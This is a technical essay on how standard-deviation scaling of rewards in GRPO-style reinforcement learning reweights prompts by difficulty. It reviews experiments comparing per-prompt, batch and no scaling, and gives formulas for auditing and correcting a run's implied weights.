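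Levy concluded that single outcomes are so noisy that training on them usually does harm. But scaling alone could produce such a result, since it would push a correct answer of 60 toward 100. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not having removed the scaling and says that this weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes. Drift toward extremes does not explain another of the thesis's experiments, in which models trained on the outcomes of real events settled on 50% for every question. A policy that reaches this point tends to stay there, because a group provides no training signal when all its forecasts are 50%, but this does not explain how the policy got there.

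When the reward compares a forecast with a fixed probability, each forecast has only one possible reward, and a forecast equal to that probability always earns the most, so scaling can't make another answer better. Levy used current Polymarket prices as the reference and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose forecasts were closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Bereket and Leskovec note that reliable probabilities are often unavailable in advance. Where they exist, a model trained to match them also learns their errors, which training on actual outcomes could correct.

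## What training comparisons show about scaling

Scaling can change which answer is best in forecasting, but on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards it changes only how much each prompt counts. The unequal weights may help. Ge and colleagues, who proposed IS-GRPO, argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a suitable step size.

### A step size for each prompt

A gradient step follows the slope at the current parameters, but the slope changes along the way. The rate of this change is the *curvature*. If an objective's curvature is never larger than $L$, a step of $\eta$ times the gradient raises the objective by at least

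$$\eta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2-\frac L2\,\eta^2\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 .$$

This is largest at $\eta=1/L$, so a flatter objective allows longer steps.

For 0/1 rewards, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits the curvature of the expected reward. Suppose a policy has one parameter and chooses between two answers, giving the correct one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The second derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is the reward variance and $1-2p$ is at most 1 in size, the curvature never exceeds the variance. The variance is 0.0475 at a 5% success rate and 0.25 at 50%, so the bound allows a step about five times as long at 5%. The actual curvature can be much smaller than the bound, and is zero at 50%.

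Ge and colleagues extend this to log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The curvature of prompt $i$'s objective is then at most $4X^2\sigma_i^2$, where $X$ is the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of prompt $i$'s rewards.

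This bound holds only at the current parameters, and the variance can grow during the step, so the bound isn't enough to justify dividing by the variance. Ge and colleagues show that the curvature stays below $\tfrac52X^2\sigma_i$ within a distance of $\sigma_i/X$, which suggests a step of $2/(5X^2\sigma_i)$ times the gradient. The gradient is at most $2X\sigma_i^2$ long, so the step covers at most $4\sigma_i/(5X)$ and stays where this second bound holds. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a step of this form.

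An unscaled update uses the same step size for all prompts, so the step must be small enough for the prompt with the highest curvature. In this analysis, that step size is $1/X^2$. The scaled step is larger whenever $\sigma_i$ is below 0.4, which happens when the success rate is below 20% or above 80%.

To compare the two methods over a whole run, Ge and colleagues assume that no two prompts share features, which makes the prompts' gradients orthogonal. Each step trains on one of $n$ prompts, chosen at random. After $T$ steps of unscaled training, the smallest expected squared gradient reached on prompt $i$ is at most

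$$\frac{2n(1-p_{i,0})X^2}{T},$$

where $p_{i,0}$ is the prompt's initial success probability. Scaling multiplies this bound by 2.5 times the prompt's standard deviation, averaged over the steps. Averaged over prompts as well, the factor is called $C(T)$. The bound for scaled training is better on average if $C(T)<1$, which requires an average standard deviation below 0.4.

A smaller upper bound does not prove that training is faster. The bound also concerns gradients, which are small both on prompts the policy almost never solves and on prompts it has mastered. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs described below, $C(T)$ was already below 1 during the first 100 steps, when scaled and unscaled training performed alike. Ge and colleagues conclude that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a visible gain.

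The orthogonality assumption matters most, because it rules out conflict between prompts. If improving performance on one prompt never worsens it on another, the weights affect only how fast performance on each prompt improves, so they can reasonably be called step sizes. If prompts share parameters, the weights also determine which prompts improve at the expense of others. Ge and colleagues compared the gradients of 4,950 pairs of prompts and found them nearly orthogonal at the start of training but increasingly coupled later.

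A second theorem drops the orthogonality assumption and so allows for conflict, but it applies to IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in a way that cancels the weights. The exact version of IS-GRPO therefore follows the gradient of average accuracy.

Ge and colleagues found some evidence in a real model that curvature is linked to reward variance. They estimated curvature from the squared gradients of log-probabilities, and this estimate had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint. They found no significant correlation between different checkpoints. Their estimate is related to the curvature in the theorem but is not identical to it.

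### Where scaling helped

Ge and colleagues trained separate Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B models on 4,695 easier and 1,909 harder problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Each was trained for 500 steps with groups of eight. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 problems from MATH, a harder collection, and tested it on the same problems. All methods subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward. The table shows final accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs with different random seeds. The 7B results average the last three evaluations.

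| Model and test | Per-prompt scaling | Batch scaling | No scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier GSM8K | 97.2 ± 0.4% | 96.1 ± 0.5% | 95.1 ± 0.6% |
| 1.5B, harder GSM8K | 87.1 ± 1.2% | 85.3 ± 1.3% | 84.2 ± 1.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 ± 0.9% | 55.7 ± 1.1% | 54.1 ± 1.3% |
| 7B, training problems | 85.9 ± 0.6% | 85.4 ± 0.6% | 86.1 ± 0.6% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, per-prompt scaling scored highest on all three tests. It led batch scaling by 1.8 points on the harder GSM8K problems, but that is less than twice the standard error of about 1.0. The MATH result is stronger, with a lead of 2.6 points and a standard error of about 0.8, and it comes from problems outside the GSM8K training set.

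The learning rate probably doesn't explain these gains. Ge and colleagues tried five rates and trained every method with the one that worked best without scaling, which, if anything, favors the unscaled method. They report similar results when each method used its own best rate.

The three methods overlapped for the first 100 steps, and most of the gap between them opened in the middle of training. By step 300, accuracy on the harder GSM8K problems was about 85% with per-prompt scaling, 80% with batch scaling and 78% without scaling. The lead of per-prompt scaling over unscaled training then shrank from about 7 points to 3. Per-prompt scaling seems more likely to have sped up learning than to have raised final accuracy, though longer runs would be needed to confirm this.

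Ge and colleagues attribute the gap to success rates spreading out in mid-training, which makes the per-prompt divisors vary more. But in groups of eight, those divisors differ by a factor of at most 1.5.

At 7 billion parameters, the three methods' averages were within about one standard deviation of each other. The model could already solve 68% of the problems before training, so relatively few prompts produced an update, and those had similar success rates. IS-GRPO reached 87.1 ± 0.6%, one point above unscaled training. Its lead was 3.5 points at step 50, after it had tried every problem and could stop drawing the solved ones. This advantage comes from how it chooses prompts, which an unscaled method could also do.

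A second 7B run used harder problems and a held-out test, the AMC mathematics competition. After 400 steps, per-prompt scaling led batch scaling by about 2 points and unscaled training by about 6. Each method had only one seed, and scores at individual checkpoints were noisy because the test is small.

### What the Dr. GRPO experiments changed

The best-known experiments against scaling are the original Dr. GRPO runs from March 2025. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with 0/1 rewards, using GRPO in one run and Dr. GRPO in the other, and tested both models on five mathematics benchmarks. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. Liu and colleagues present this as more efficient training at the same accuracy.

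Dr. GRPO removes both length division and scaling, and the paper has no run that removes only one. Removing length division probably explains the shorter answers, because scaling divides by the same number for every response to a prompt, whatever its length. Scaling could still affect length indirectly, by giving more weight to hard prompts that need longer answers.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, tested this more directly by comparing scaling within each prompt's group, scaling within each minibatch (the responses used for one parameter update) and no scaling. The three versions did not differ significantly in benchmark performance or in how much responses lengthened during training. This supports the view that Dr. GRPO's effect on length came from removing the length division.

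Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7B model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems), which they reported as a record for its size. They did not train a matching model with GRPO, so the score provides little evidence about scaling. In *GPG*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the result with the released code and got 30.0%, or nine problems.

### Removing only the division

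Chu and colleagues tested scaling separately. Their method, GPG, is a plain policy gradient without clipping or a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and averaged the scores on five benchmarks, including AMC 2023, which is also shown separately.

| Method | Average | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPG, centered only | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| GPG, centered and scaled | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| GPG, centered, corrected for silent groups | 47.8% | 62.5% |
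| GRPO | 43.7% | 62.5% |
| Dr. GRPO, from released code | 43.7% | 50.0% |

Scaling raised GPG's average by 1.4 points. The entire gain comes from the AMC test, where the scaled model solved three more of the 40 problems than the unscaled one. The changes on the other four tests roughly cancel.

The correction in the third row had a larger effect, although it does not reweight prompts. It multiplies the whole update by the number of groups in the batch divided by the number of non-silent groups, so silent groups no longer dilute the average. This factor ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 during training. Chu and colleagues suggest that scaling helped for a similar reason, because dividing by a standard deviation below 1 also enlarges the update. If so, a better learning-rate schedule could provide the same benefit without changing the prompts' weights.

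*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested several variants of GRPO on OLMo-2-1B, training each run on GSM8K for 80 steps with groups of eight. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526 with one seed, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds. These gains of 0.003 and 0.018 are about as large as the differences between two seeds of the same variant, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.018.

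These gains also include the effect of removing length division. Hou's variant that replaces length division with a constant but keeps the scaling is a better comparison. The average accuracies of the four variants Hou tried ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, with Dr. GRPO at the top, so removing only the scaling gained between 0 and 4 percentage points. This is weak evidence in Dr. GRPO's favor, because the experiment used only two seeds and 80 steps.

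Hou's paper also suggests that scaling helps when the grader makes mistakes. With 10% of the training verdicts reversed at random, the model kept 91% of its accuracy gain with one seed and 106% with the other. Reversing a share $\epsilon$ of the verdicts multiplies the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by $1-2\epsilon$, and Hou argues that scaling cancels this factor exactly.

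But the reversals also change the standard deviation. In large groups, the expected scaled update becomes

$$\frac{(1-2\epsilon)\,\nabla p}{\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}},\qquad \tilde p=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)p .$$

With 10% of verdicts reversed, a prompt with a 5% success rate has 1.44 times the weight of one at 50%, instead of 2.29 times. The errors move the scaled objective closer to plain accuracy. Without scaling, every prompt's expected gradient is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate, and AdamW largely compensates for this. The robustness that Hou observed is therefore evidence for scaling only if an unscaled run with the same errors does worse.

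### Prompt, batch or no scaling

Three other projects compared per-prompt scaling with a divisor shared by the whole batch. In *Part I*, researchers at Alibaba and several universities trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on easy and hard sets of 5,000 problems each. They subtracted the group's mean reward, then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Models trained with the batch version were clearly more accurate. The researchers plotted the results as smoothed curves with shaded bands that show fluctuations within a run, not differences between seeds.

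They also compared batch normalization with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Removing the division made training more stable on easy problems, where rewards soon became nearly uniform and the standard deviation fell, but made little difference on hard problems. They relate the instability to Liu and colleagues' "difficulty bias," but a divisor shared by all prompts cannot favor prompts of a particular difficulty within a step. Their other explanation, that a shrinking divisor makes all the updates too large, fits better.

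In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems with Python tools. Its average accuracy over five competition tests was 24.1% with group-mean centering and batch scaling, compared with 22.6% with GRPO. About 70% of that gap comes from one test, AIME 2025. The methods also used different estimates of the KL penalty, so the result does not isolate the effect of scaling.

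In another experiment, they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems and 0% on the test, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. If the last figure comes from 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, it is only 12 correct answers. This version of REINFORCE++ also subtracts the batch's mean reward instead of the group's, so the two methods differ in baseline as well as divisor.

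The largest comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8B model on mathematics with groups of 16 and measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems. To separate the speed of learning from its eventual limit, they fitted the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the level that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

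In Khatri and colleagues' runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, per-prompt scaling, batch scaling and no scaling performed similarly. They chose batch scaling for their full recipe, ScaleRL, because it was theoretically sound and performed marginally better. They then trained ScaleRL for 16,000 GPU-hours and repeated the run with per-prompt scaling. The fitted final performance levels differed by no more than 0.02, the margin of error they estimated from three runs of the same recipe.

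The difference in this study is within the margin of error, so it does not confirm that batch scaling is better, although Hu and colleagues cite it for that. It doesn't show that the methods are equivalent either, because gains as large as most of those that Ge and colleagues found over batch scaling could go undetected with a margin of two percentage points.

The long runs also leave out many of the prompts on which the methods differ most. ScaleRL permanently removes a problem once its success rate reaches 90%, so few very easy problems remain for per-prompt scaling to upweight. Khatri and colleagues ran the shorter comparison before adding this rule to their recipe.

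All of these comparisons use rewards that take only two values, which limits how far scaling can change the balance between prompts. The effects were larger with the learned reward model in the DARLING experiments and in the calibration experiments on uncertain events. Results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence about whether scaling is safe for other kinds of reward.

### What published recipes use

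Developers have not settled on one rule for scaling rewards. DeepSeek used per-prompt scaling in both DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, and ByteDance and Tsinghua kept it in DAPO. Mistral had measured no significant difference, but used minibatch scaling for all experiments in *Magistral* to avoid giving extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. ScaleRL centers rewards within each prompt's group, then divides them by the standard deviation of all the centered rewards in the batch.

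A recipe's success is weak evidence for its scaling rule, because recipes differ in many other ways. Khatri and colleagues found that the loss function, numerical precision and the handling of outdated samples mattered most. In their early experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the fitted final success rate from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than any change they found from altering the scaling.

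### What average accuracy hides

A change in priorities can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose that two equally frequent prompts depend on one setting $u$:

$$p_A=0.60-0.4u-u^2,\qquad p_B=0.05+0.4u-u^2 .$$

Average accuracy is $0.325-u^2$, so unscaled training settles at $u=0$. Scaled training with large groups settles at $u\approx0.063$, where the slope of the arcsine objective is zero.

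| | Unscaled | Scaled, large groups | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 60.0% | 57.1% | −2.9 |
| Accuracy on B | 5.0% | 7.1% | +2.1 |
| Average accuracy | 32.5% | 32.1% | −0.4 |
| Average pass@32 | 90.3% | 95.3% | +5.0 |

Average accuracy has zero slope at the setting where it is highest, so a small move away from that setting lowers the average in proportion to the square of the move, while each prompt's accuracy changes in proportion to the move itself. Here B's success rate rises by more than 40% relative to its original value, and the average falls by only 0.4 points.

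Most of the experiments above could not detect such a small difference. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Ge and colleagues' 7B runs, each method would need about 18 runs for a gap of 0.4 points to reach twice its standard error. A change of method could therefore alter which problems the model solves without producing a significant difference in average accuracy.

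Sorting held-out problems by difficulty makes the change easier to see. Before comparing methods, a trainer can estimate the starting model's success rate on each problem, use those rates to sort the problems into difficulty bands, and keep the same bands for every run. Ge and colleagues' easy and hard GSM8K results can't be used for this because they come from models trained on separate sets of problems, so easy and hard problems never competed within a run.

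Hu and colleagues broke down results by difficulty, using logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people, but REINFORCE++ did better on all puzzles with four or more. GRPO averaged 55.7 and REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1. If extra weight on hard prompts were the main difference, GRPO should have done relatively better on the harder puzzles. But the methods also used different baselines, and the eight-person puzzles were harder than anything in training, so the pattern cannot be attributed to scaling.

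Pass@32 rises when a model begins to solve problems it had almost always failed, as in the example. The chance that all 32 attempts are correct rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solves. Large-group scaling gives extra weight to both kinds of problem, so it could improve both measures while lowering average accuracy.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used both measures alongside average accuracy on Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. It found that scaling generally made final performance worse, so the results give no sign that scaling traded average accuracy for gains at the extremes.

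When a run mixes tasks, each task needs its own results, because a combined average could conceal a shift in progress from one task to another. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics and programming and fitted a separate curve to each. The estimated final success rate was 0.595 on mathematics and 0.615 on programming. A model trained only on mathematics had an estimated rate of 0.610 on that subject. They did not vary the scaling in the mixed run, so their results don't show whether per-prompt scaling shifts progress from one subject to the other.

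## Auditing a run and correcting the weights

A trainer doesn't need a second training run to find out how scaling has changed the weights. If the rewards are all 0 or 1, those the run already produces are enough to estimate the weights. The estimates are of little use until someone has written down the intended weights to compare them with.

### Stating the intended weights

An intended weight is how much a gain on one prompt, task or part of the reward should count relative to a gain on another. For prompts, the simplest choice is to count a percentage point of success the same on every prompt, which makes the intended weight equal to the sampling frequency. A trainer who cares more about drug doses than film trivia can instead count gains on drug-dose prompts ten times as much. Tasks with different graders need an exchange rate, such as one essay point for two percentage points of math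 success. Rewards with several parts also need one, such as the number of formatting faults that are as bad as one wrong answer.

### What to log

For every group, including those a filter later discards, the log should hold the prompt, its task, the mean reward, the standard deviation $S$, whether the group was silent, and the size of its update. Bay and Yearick point out that $S$ is computed from the sampled rewards alone, so recording it does not require knowing the true success probability. They have published a small set of diagnostic functions with their formulas. If the reward has several parts, the log should also hold each part's standard deviation, because the total is not enough to tell which part varied.

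The average absolute advantage is a cheap stand-in for update size, but only within a task, as Wu and colleagues found. It leaves out the second factor on the right of the inequality

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\le\mathbb E\big(|A|\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert\big),$$

and that factor can differ between tasks. A run that mixes tasks therefore needs occasional measurements of the gradient itself, task by task.

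### Estimating the implied weights

For 0/1 rewards and GRPO's scaling, the implied weight of a prompt is $\mathbb E(S)/(p(1-p))$. The average of $S^2$ is $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$, so the log gives an estimate without any separate estimate of $p$:

$$\text{implied weight}\approx\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\text{mean of }S}{\text{mean of }S^2}.$$

Both means count silent groups as zeros. For prompts with a success rate $p$ of 5% and groups of eight, a weight of 2.47 estimated from a hundred groups has a standard error of about 0.06. If a band contains prompts of mixed difficulty, the formula gives an average of their weights in which each prompt counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$. With graded rewards, the formula is only a rough guide, because small groups can change the direction of a prompt's update as well as its size.

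The difficulty bands must come from separate samples, such as an evaluation of the current checkpoint. If the trainer sorts groups by their own success rates, groups with one correct answer in eight seem to have 1.51 times the weight of evenly split groups. The true ratio between prompts with 5% and 50% success rates is 1.33. Sorting this way also puts groups whose rewards are all equal in separate bands from the rest, where the formula gives zero divided by zero.

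### An audit with three kinds of prompt

Suppose a run uses GRPO with groups of eight and 0/1 rewards. Hard prompts (5% success rate) make up 30% of the data, medium prompts (50% success rate) make up 50%, and easy prompts (95% success rate) make up 20%. The trainer wants to maximize average accuracy, so each type's intended share of the total weight equals its share of the data. The exact binomial sum gives the following values, which measurements from a long log would approach.

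| Success probability | Intended share | Silent groups | Mean of $S$ | Mean of $S^2$ | Implied weight | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 66% | 0.117 | 0.042 | 2.47 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.464 | 0.219 | 1.86 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 66% | 0.117 | 0.042 | 2.47 | 23% |

Each type's actual share is its prompt frequency times its implied weight, divided by the sum of that product over all three types. Medium prompts have lost seven percentage points of influence, four to hard prompts and three to easy ones. The medium share would fall to 37% with groups of 16 and to 30% with very large groups.

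The right way to measure the effect of scaling is to compare the scaled and unscaled updates on the same groups. If the difference between the mean gradients of correct and wrong answers has the same length on every prompt, hard prompts supply 12% of the total update size in this run, and would have supplied 10% without scaling. Scaling therefore raises their share, even though it remains far below their 30% share of the data.

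This audit can fail to detect redrawing. If the code samples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group and logs only that group, the means of $S$ and $S^2$ rise by the same factor, so the estimated weight stays at 2.47. The actual weight is 7.3, because the code draws 2.97 groups on average to get a mixed one. The trainer can detect this only by logging how many groups the code drew for each prompt.

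### Warning signs

With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, a mixed group never has a standard deviation below 0.33. A smaller nonzero value means that a bonus, a penalty or a graded score produced the difference. The trainer can choose the smallest reward gap that matters, add up the absolute advantages in groups whose rewards span less than that gap, and read some of those responses. If these groups supply a large share of the total absolute advantage across all groups, dividing by the standard deviation is enlarging differences that the trainer considers unimportant.

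Results that change with group size are harder to interpret, because larger groups also reduce noise. Four runs, with and without scaling at group sizes of 8 and 32, can separate the causes. If larger groups shift success from medium-difficulty prompts toward the easiest and hardest ones only in the scaled runs, the weights are the likely cause.

When a model reports probabilities, its calibration needs a separate check at every checkpoint, because calibration can worsen without this showing in the accuracy, as happened in the CRISPR experiment.

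A falling average reward together with better results on rarely solved prompts suggests that prompts are competing. The trainer can check this by computing the agreement scores of Barakat and colleagues for whole difficulty bands. If band $b$ has frequency $f_b$, average gradient $g_b$ and weight $\omega_b$, a small update changes average accuracy at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_b\sum_c f_b\,\omega_b\,f_c\;g_b\cdot g_c .$$

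The trainer can compute this sum once with the implied weights and once with all weights equal to 1. If the sum is negative only with the implied weights, scaling explains the falling reward at that checkpoint. For the terms with $b=c$, the two gradients should come from separate halves of the samples, because noise would otherwise inflate those terms.

### From a chosen objective to advantages

If the goal is average accuracy, the correction for the audited run is to center the rewards and either leave them unscaled or divide the whole batch by one number. The shares then return to 30%, 50% and 20%. Weights for particular prompts or tasks can be applied as fixed multipliers after centering, and known differences in sampling rates require weights inversely proportional to those rates.

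A trainer who wants the weight to depend on difficulty can choose an increasing function $F(p)$ and derive the advantages from it. The recipe of Thrampoulidis and colleagues multiplies the centered reward by the slope of $F$ at the group's observed success rate $\hat p$:

$$A_i=F'(\hat p)\,(r_i-\hat p).$$

The correction adds one line to existing GRPO code, which multiplies each scaled advantage by $F'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ before clipping. The square root cancels GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

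For example, $F(p)=2\sqrt p$ has slope $1/\sqrt p$. In large groups, it gives a prompt at 5% success 3.2 times the weight of one at 50%, and a prompt at 95% only 0.73 times. Unlike the arcsine, it favors hard prompts without favoring easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also propose adding $\lambda$ times the entropy of the 0/1 reward to GRPO's arcsine. With $\lambda=1$, the weights at 5%, 50% and 95% are 7.5, 2 and 1.6. If $\lambda$ is above about 1.5, the objective decreases over some range of success rates, and above about 1.85 it is highest at a success rate below 100%.

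One such rule multiplies GRPO's advantage by the share of wrong answers. In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its single-attempt accuracy averaged 20.5% across three competition tests, compared with 21.3% for GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the new rule solved 74.4% and GRPO solved 72.5%. One would expect this trade-off from putting more weight on hard prompts, but the gain at 256 attempts is only about two more problems out of 100, after one run of 40 steps.

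### Why a response should not set its own weight

The recipe follows the chosen objective exactly only when groups are very large. In small groups, $\hat p$ is computed partly from the response whose advantage it multiplies, which reintroduces the kind of bias a ratio estimator has.

The slope of pass@2 is $2(1-p)$, so the recipe multiplies each centered reward by $2(1-\hat p)$. A correct answer raises $\hat p$, which lowers its own multiplier, and a wrong answer has the opposite effect. If only one of eight answers is correct, its multiplier is 1.75, whereas an estimate from the other seven would give 2. The multiplier is therefore correlated with the gradient it multiplies, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages.

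The theorem of Davis and Recht gives the exact result. Let $s$ again be the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$. The observed rate is $(s+1)/G$ if the response is correct and $s/G$ if it is wrong, so the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$c_s=2\left(1-\frac{s+1}{G}\right)^2+2\,\frac sG\left(1-\frac sG\right).$$

Averaging over the binomial distribution of $s$, whose mean is $(G-1)p$, gives the implied weight

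$$\kappa(p)=\frac{2(G-1)(G-2)}{G^2}\left(1-p+\frac1{G-2}\right).$$

Apart from a common factor, a small group size $G$ adds $1/(G-2)$ to every prompt's weight. With groups of eight, the added weight is one sixth, more than three times the intended weight of 0.05 for a prompt with a 95% success rate.

| Weight relative to $p=0.5$, groups of eight | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for pass@2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
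| Multiplier from the whole group | 1.675 | 0.325 |
| Multiplier from the other seven answers | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The last row is exact because the other seven answers are independent of the response. For larger $k$, the response must still be left out, but this alone doesn't make the result exact. The slope of pass@3 is $3(1-p)^2$, and squaring a noisy estimate of the share of wrong answers gives too large a result on average. With seven other answers, the average square is 14% too large at $p=0.5$ and 3.7 times the correct value at $p=0.95$.

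Thrampoulidis and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. If $w$ of the other $G-1$ answers are wrong, the chance that $k-1$ of them, drawn without replacement, are all wrong is

$$W_i=\binom{w}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{G-1}{k-1}.$$

The weight $W_i$ has mean exactly $(1-p)^{k-1}$. The full advantage is $k\,W_i\,(r_i-b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. Because $W_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on the other responses, the baseline term has zero expectation and $W_i$ can be averaged separately from response $i$. The expected update is therefore $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, the true gradient of pass@k.

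The exact weights can leave many groups without an update. For pass@4 in groups of eight, a group with six or more correct answers contributes nothing, and the formula is undefined if $k$ exceeds $G$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the biased multiplier $(1-\hat p)^{k-1}$ still gives a signal in these cases. They compared the exact weights with the biased multiplier on arithmetic problems, using a half-billion-parameter model and groups of eight. The exact weights did better when training aimed at pass@2, but when it aimed at pass@3, the biased multiplier did better at larger numbers of attempts. Both versions multiplied GRPO's scaled advantages, so neither followed the gradient of pass@k, and the experiment does not test the fully unbiased method.

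#### Any polynomial slope

Pass@k is a special case of a construction by Davis and Recht. The implied weight under any rule of this kind is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $G-1$, written in what mathematicians call the Bernstein basis, with the gaps $c_s$ as coefficients. A trainer can therefore match any slope of that degree exactly. If the desired slope is $\sum_j a_jp^j$, the gaps are

$$c_s=\sum_j a_j\binom sj\bigg/\binom{G-1}j .$$

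Each quotient is the chance that $j$ answers drawn without replacement from the others are all correct. Its average is $p^j$. For pass@k, the formula gives $k$ times the combinatorial weights above.

Suppose the trainer of the audited run decides that a gain on a hard prompt should count 1.5 times as much as one on a medium prompt, and a gain on an easy prompt half as much. The line $(14-10p)/9$ passes through these three weights. With groups of eight, the trainer multiplies each answer's leave-one-out advantage by $(14-10s/7)/9$, where $s$ is the number of correct answers among the other seven. This factor ranges from 1.56 when the others are all wrong to 0.44 when they are all correct, and the expected weights are exactly 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

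The weights cannot exactly match slopes that are not polynomials, such as those of the logarithm and the arcsine, at any finite group size, since both grow without limit near $p=0$. For these, the trainer can use the earlier approximation, which sets $c_s$ to the slope at $s/(G-1)$. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ if the objective is sufficiently smooth.

### Reweighting from the run's history

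Another source of weights is the record of earlier batches. Yang and colleagues, who argue that group-relative advantages are biased against hard prompts, use it in a method called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate. Each batch moves $C$ toward that batch's accuracy, by a fraction equal to the standard deviation of $C$'s recent values. Their formula for the multiplier simplifies to

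$$\lambda e^{\,C-\hat p}\ \text{ for correct answers},\qquad \lambda e^{\,\hat p-C}\ \text{ for wrong answers},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. If $C$ is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct, the method multiplies its advantage by 1.45 and those of the wrong answers by 0.69, apart from $\lambda$. If seven are correct, the two factors change places.

Since $C$ comes from earlier batches, the theorem of Davis and Recht applies to each step, and we can compute the implied weights. The table shows them for groups of eight, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate.

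| Rule | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 1 | 1 |
| Centering with HA-DW, $C=0.5$ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GRPO with HA-DW, $C=0.5$ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| GRPO with HA-DW, $C=0.7$ | 2.15 | 1.47 |

Centering alone weights all prompts equally, which makes average accuracy the objective. Adding HA-DW makes the weights unequal, so it does not restore that objective. When added to GRPO, HA-DW moves the weights toward those of the large-group arcsine objective, whose ratio is 2.29, correcting part of the shortfall that small groups cause relative to it. HA-DW also increases the weight of easy prompts, although Yang and colleagues describe it as reducing exploitation of these prompts. On an easy prompt, the stronger penalty for rare wrong answers outweighs the weaker reward for correct ones. As $C$ rises during training, the objective shifts further toward hard prompts.

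Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They reported higher average scores in all nine combinations, with gains of 0.9 to 2.9 points on mathematics and 1.6 to 3.4 on programming. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, the mathematics average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and gains were significant on each of the five benchmarks across five independent runs. On MATH500, one of those benchmarks, scores rose by 3.4 points on hard problems and stayed about the same on easier ones.

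HA-DW gained 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, but it also lengthens responses, and with an equal budget of generated tokens the gain was 1.5 points. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed $C$ of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave gains of 1.3 to 1.6 points, so most of the benefit does not appear to depend on the history. When the researchers reversed some of the training rewards on hard prompts, the lead over GRPO shrank to 0.6 points, as expected of a method that relies more on those prompts.

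The effect of $\lambda$ is harder to explain. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the average from 47.4% to 48.7%, more than half of the total gain. But $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage by the same number, which should have had little effect in these runs because they used AdamW without a KL penalty. Gradient clipping may be involved, since a larger $\lambda$ makes more updates reach the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable $\lambda$ brings the average advantage closer to its ideal value. However, the suitable range depends on the prompt, and their runs use one value for all prompts.

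All three baseline algorithms divide by the group's standard deviation, so the experiments support adding HA-DW to training that uses this scaling. They do not show whether HA-DW would beat centering alone or a difficulty weighting chosen in advance.
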